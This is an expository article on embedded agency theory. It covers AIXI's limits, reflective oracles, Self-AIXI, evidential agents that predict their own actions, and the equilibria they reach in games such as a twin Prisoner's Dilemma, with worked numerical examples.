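AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal learner, gives each computable environment a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. At each step, it finds the plan with the highest expected total reward, discounting later rewards, and takes that plan's first action.

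If the true environment has a program of K bits, this prior's expected total log loss is at most K bits more than that of a predictor that knew the environment from the start, however long the agent lives. But this guarantee requires the prior to give the true environment positive weight, and it gives none to an environment that contains another AIXI. Although a program can approximate AIXI's predictions from below by running more and more hypotheses for longer, it can't approximate AIXI's choices in the same way, because it would have to decide which of two actions is better while its estimates of both could still change.

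AIXI has no hypotheses about its own actions, because it plans them instead of predicting them. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) shows why this is a problem with the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its circuits and makes it misbehave. A robot that worked like AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly once inside.

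An obvious fix is to have one universal mixture predict the whole sequence of actions and observations. But the agent's actions then come from a process too complex for the mixture to contain, as Wyeth found after first thinking that this approach solved the problem. The agent may still learn to predict its observations, but it is not guaranteed to.

### A set of hypotheses that contains its own users

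Kalai and Lehrer said that a player's prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives positive probability to what actually happens, including how the other players behave. This condition is hard to meet when all the players are learning.

Suppose two people play Matching Pennies repeatedly. The first player, who wants the coins to match, thinks the second always plays heads or always plays tails. After one round he thinks he knows which, so his best policy is to copy her last move. She had made the same assumption about him, so copying was not among her hypotheses. If we add it, she will eventually recognise it and alternate between heads and tails to avoid a match. Alternating was not among his hypotheses, and adding it changes his policy again.

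The set of hypotheses must be a fixed point, meaning that it contains the best policies for agents whose priors are over that set. We can't avoid this requirement by including every possible policy, because there are uncountably many and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found such a set in 2016 using reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may use the same oracle. Their hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to a reflective oracle can generate. Such a program can also form a weighted mixture of these hypotheses and query the oracle for the act with the higher expected value, and the oracle breaks any ties. The agent that uses the mixture is therefore also such a program, so its hypotheses include environments that contain it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable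 Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* extends the solution to agents that predict their own acts.

Some of these programs can run forever, and the oracle has to divide the probability that they do so between the possible outputs. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may treat its probability of outputting 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, this choice does not stop the mixture's predictions from converging to the truth, but it affects the mixture in a way unrelated to simplicity.

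### Self-AIXI

Catt and colleagues' Self-AIXI (2023) uses one mixture to model its environment and another to model its own policy. It updates the first only on observations and the second only on its own acts. To value an act, Self-AIXI adds the expected immediate reward to the discounted value of what would follow if it then behaved as its policy mixture predicts. It takes the act with the highest total.

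This is only one step of planning, but its effects can build up. Once the policy mixture has learned that the agent always plans one step ahead, its predictions include that planning. Planning one step using these predictions then amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on. Catt and colleagues used this idea to prove that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's, under two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among its hypotheses. They did not show this, but reflective oracles can guarantee it. The second is the sensibly off-policy condition discussed earlier.

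Wyeth argues that the off-policy condition essentially assumes the conclusion, and gives an example in which it can fail. An agent wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but it could also jump in and let itself sink. Say that reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put 0.8 and drowning 0. If the agent gives itself a 0.7 chance of swimming once it is in the water, jumping has an expected value of 0.7, so it never jumps and never learns that it would have swum.

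An agent that planned both steps together would jump and then swim. But it would assume it would carry out its plan, which is the mistake the cleaning robot makes in the radioactive room. Wyeth concludes that there seem to be inherent trade-offs. An agent that predicts its later actions can allow for losing control of them, but it may also doubt itself without good reason.

### Conditioning on the next act or on a whole policy

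Wyeth's own agent is evidential and uses a single mixture, built with a reflective oracle, to predict acts and observations together. It chooses the act a with the highest value of

E[total discounted reward | history, a].

The agent conditions on its next action but uses the mixture to predict its later actions. This is one of several ways to apply evidential decision theory (EDT) to a sequence of choices.

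*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) defines an action version and a policy version of evidential decision theory. Under the action version, the agent plans ahead but treats each act as evidence only about what happens after it takes that act. Under the policy version, the agent treats everything it would do for the rest of its life as evidence from the start. Causal decision theory (CDT) needs only one version, because a causal agent does not treat the acts it is considering as evidence.

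The two evidential versions disagree in a medical example. A parasite makes people ill and more likely to pet kittens, although petting kittens is harmless. A man can pay a doctor to test him for the parasite and remove it. If he doesn't go, he may later meet a kitten. Under either version he would refuse to pet it, since petting it would be evidence that he has the parasite. Under the policy version, he already counts this refusal as evidence that he is healthy, so he doesn't go to the doctor. Under the action version, he doesn't have that evidence until he meets a kitten, so he goes. A causal agent goes to the doctor and also pets the kitten.

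The action version seems better here, because in the policy version the man takes reassurance about his health from his policy before he has met a kitten. But both versions can lead an agent to avoid information. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Everitt and colleagues find that both kinds of evidential agent avoid looking, because they would take both boxes once they had seen the contents. An updateless agent could look without losing anything, since it would keep to its policy of taking one box.

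Both versions require the agent to give every act some probability, because otherwise the conditional probabilities are undefined. A universal mixture meets this requirement, because some program produces any given finite history. Wyeth's agent therefore never divides by zero, but its predictions about an act it has almost ruled out may still be poor.

Wyeth argues that this agent learns to predict what will happen, including its own actions, because the oracle puts the agent's behaviour among its hypotheses. It is less clear whether the agent also learns to act well. A theorem in the post was meant to show that the agent is close to optimal if it is sufficiently confident that it will keep choosing in this way. Wyeth now doubts that the theorem is true as stated and has marked it as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it does not expect to take.

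### Hypotheses about the agent and its world together

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a family of "embedded Bayesian agents". Their hypotheses are whole "universes", each of which specifies how the agent will behave as well as how its surroundings will respond. If w(λ) is the agent's present weight for universe λ, then taking act a changes the weight to

w(λ | a) = w(λ) × λ(a) / ρ(a),

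where λ(a) is the probability of a in that universe and ρ(a) is the average of this probability over all universes. The agent makes the same update when it considers an act, so each possible act comes with its own view of which universe the agent is in. If every universe is deterministic, considering an act rules out all the universes in which the agent does something else.

Suppose an agent is about to play one round of a game with someone who may think as it does. It gives weight 0.4 to a universe where both cooperate, 0.4 to one where both defect, and 0.1 to each of the two universes where only one cooperates. If it considers cooperating, only the two universes where it cooperates remain, and the other player cooperates with probability 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If it considers defecting, that probability is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

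If the agent kept separate beliefs about itself and its surroundings, each player would cooperate with probability 1/2 and the agent's act would carry no information about the other player. The paper measures the connection for a given universe by

log [w(λ) / (w(policy) × w(surroundings))],

which it calls the degree of functional similarity. For the universe where both cooperate, this is log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.68 bits. If it is zero for every universe, the embedded agent behaves exactly like an agent with separate beliefs.

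These agents use the action version of sequential EDT. Some plan without limit, and others plan k steps ahead and then rely on their self-predictions. The paper conditions on acts, rather than treating them as interventions, partly because current AI models trained to predict long sequences can estimate conditional probabilities but do not easily represent interventions. It offers its agents as an idealised picture of models that predict both actions and observations. It notes that developers usually train such a model further on past rewards, and do not use its predictions of a changing future to improve its behaviour.

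| Design | What it predicts | How it chooses | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-AIXI | Observations and its own acts, with separate mixtures | Best next act, assuming it then behaves as predicted | Behaviour approaches AIXI's, given the two assumptions above |
| Wyeth's agent | Acts and observations, with one mixture | Best next act as evidence, assuming it then behaves as predicted | Predictions become accurate, but no proof that its choices become nearly optimal |
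| Embedded Bayesian agents | Acts and observations, with one mixture of universes | Best plan of k steps or without limit, with each act as evidence | Predictions become accurate and play approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium, under conditions given below |

The choice between one mixture and two may matter less than the table suggests. Wyeth points out that with reflective oracles, each approach gives every history at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. So Self-AIXI can learn that its acts and its surroundings are connected, and an agent with one mixture can learn that they are not. But the two can still disagree about acts that neither takes, and in games between similar agents the choice often depends on those acts.

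### The reflective universal inductor

An embedded Bayesian agent also needs a set of universes that includes the ones containing agents like itself. Reflective oracles can supply such a set, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds an alternative called the reflective universal inductor. This is a universal mixture ρ of all programs that may consult a certain oracle, and the oracle answers questions about ρ itself. Given a history h, a next symbol b and a number p, the oracle must answer yes if

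ρ(b | h) > p

and no if ρ(b | h) is below p. If they are equal, it may answer at random.

The definition is circular in the same way as a self-prediction. The oracle's answers affect what the programs do, the programs determine the mixture, and the mixture determines which answers are correct. The paper proves that a consistent oracle exists for every universal prior whose weights a program can approximate from below.

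Programs that run forever contribute nothing arbitrary to the inductor's predictions, which is an advantage over a reflective oracle. But every agent that uses the inductor must have the same prior, whereas agents with different priors can use the same reflective oracle. Each program must also fix in advance how many queries it will make before producing its next symbol, so an agent can plan any fixed number of steps ahead, but not without limit.

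### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose an agent plays a single Prisoner's Dilemma against its twin. It gets 5 if only it defects, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if only it cooperates. Suppose also that, whichever act it chooses, it expects the twin to choose the same one with probability r. An evidential agent then values the acts as follows:

Cooperate: 3r

Defect: r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r

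Cooperating is worth more than defecting when r exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. In the example with four universes, r is 0.8, so cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. With separate beliefs, r would be 0.5, and the agent would defect because defecting would be worth 3 and cooperating 1.5. A causal agent defects however high r is.

The twin need not be an exact copy. Suppose the agent assigns probability c to the twin being a copy and otherwise expects the twin to toss a fair coin. Then the probability that their actions match is r = (1 + c)/2, and the agent cooperates when c is above 3/7. The threshold also depends on how much the agent can gain by defecting. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 from earlier, the agent cooperates only if r exceeds 3/4.

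Past matches may not reveal r. As in Soto's example, a record of mutual defection doesn't show what the other player would do if the agent cooperated.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

To describe where embedded agents end up, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines two equilibria. A set of policies and beliefs is a *subjective embedded equilibrium* if it meets two conditions:

- Each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, with its acts counted as evidence.
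- Each agent's beliefs give the correct probability to everything that can happen under the policies the agents actually follow.

The agents may disagree about what would happen if one of them departed from its policy. In an *embedded equilibrium*, they agree because they share a probability distribution q over the universes they consider possible. This distribution might reflect that they are copies of one program. If an agent's policy gives an act probability zero, the agent uses q to work out what would follow from the act. Each agent's policy must then be the best available to it. A Nash equilibrium is the special case where, under q, the other players' policies stay the same whatever the agent does.

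In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose q implies that the players choose the same action with probability r, whichever action either of them considers. If both are certain to cooperate, each knows that cooperating yields 3 and uses q only to estimate the payoff from defecting. That expected payoff is 5 − 4r, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium whenever r is at least 1/2. If both are certain to defect, each knows that defecting yields 1 and uses q to calculate an expected payoff of 3r from cooperating, so mutual defection is an embedded equilibrium only when r is at most 1/3.

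The thresholds differ from 5/7 because a player who is certain what both will do no longer uses r to value the act it takes. If r is 0.6, an agent unsure what either player will do prefers to defect, because defecting is worth 2.6 and cooperating is worth 1.8. But two agents that already cooperate have no reason to stop, because cooperating is worth 3 to each.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

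The paper's main theorem concerns infinitely repeated games in which the agents see every move and know their own payoffs. It assumes that each agent has a prior with a grain of truth, has a mixture that gives every finite history positive probability, and always follows its best plan. Then for any ε above 0, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents' policies and beliefs form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium for the rest of the game. In this equilibrium, the agents' predictions may be off by up to ε, measured over the whole future. If all the agents have the same mixture, their behaviour also comes within ε of an embedded equilibrium.

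When the agents observe different things, they converge to a version of the equilibrium that accounts for their private but correlated histories. Agents that plan only k steps ahead need the sensibly off-policy condition for this result, and their choices are only approximately optimal. They no longer need the condition if k grows without limit and their calculations become ever more accurate. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9, rewards more than 50 steps ahead make up only about 0.5% of the total weight, so the agent's predictions of its own actions beyond that point can hardly affect its choice.

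This theorem is more informative about what agents believe than about how well they do. As described earlier, agents that have to learn their payoffs can get stuck with almost any policy because of false beliefs about the alternatives. Agents that know their payoffs are better off, but the theorem still allows both mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

Agents without any beliefs about similarity can also cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives an example in which each agent suspects that its environment copies its move. Each cooperates because it thinks this will cause the other to cooperate. The belief is false, since the players move at the same time, but neither sees anything that contradicts it.

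### Learning that the other player is a copy

In another example from the paper, two identical agents that do not know they are identical play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each cares only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other having the same policy, and 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same pool. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it is more than half sure that it faces a copy.

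Because the agents are identical and deterministic, they always make the same move. Let m be the share of policies in the pool that would have defected in every round so far against an opponent who also defected. After a run of mutual defection, each agent's probability that it faces a copy is

α / [α + (1 − α)m].

Suppose α is 0.1, 5% of the pool always defects, and the share of the rest that has not yet cooperated halves each round. After three rounds, m is about 0.17, so the probability of a copy is 0.40. After four rounds, m is about 0.11 and the probability is just over 0.50. The agents therefore defect in the first four rounds and cooperate from the fifth onwards.

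If α is 0.04 instead, the probability of a copy never rises above 0.45, because m never falls below 0.05. The agents then defect forever. Their predictions are accurate in the long run in both cases, but they earn only 1 a round here, compared with 2 in the earlier case.

The paper argues that a preference for simple hypotheses supports a large α, since a universe with two identical agents takes only about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This shows that a universe with two copies of a given program deserves more weight than one with that program and one particular different program. But α is the total weight of all universes with identical agents, and there are far more ways for two agents to differ than to be the same. α also depends on how many bits the chosen language needs to express "the same program again" and "a new program". So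 the argument supports a positive α, but not necessarily one large enough for the agents to cooperate.

### Choosing the oracle

Fixing the prior may not fix the agents' behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* leaves open whether each prior has only one reflective universal inductor, but we already know that there are many reflective oracles. In the 4-or-3 problem, an agent might understand everything except what it will choose, and the forecaster might use the same oracle to find how likely the agent is to choose A, then predict A with that probability. Depending on the oracle, the agent could then choose A with probability 0, 3/4 or 1. It predicts itself correctly in each case, and the universal prior does not determine which oracle it has.

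One response is to choose the oracle according to how well the agents do, as with the "cooperative oracles" that Garrabrant introduced in joint work with Sam Eisenstat and others. Wyeth suggests that an agent playing against copies of itself would probably want such an oracle, and that it might help repair the broken theorem. Wyeth had not studied the idea when writing the post.

A natural rule is to reject an oracle if another consistent one is better for some agent and worse for none. In the 4-or-3 problem, this rule selects the oracle under which the agent always chooses A and earns 4. But the rule can choose only among consistent outcomes. If two causal agents play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect under every reflective oracle, so the choice of oracle can't help them. For the two friends with different favourite restaurants, the rule rejects the oracles under which they may fail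 to meet, but it keeps one under which both go to the first restaurant and one under which both go to the second.
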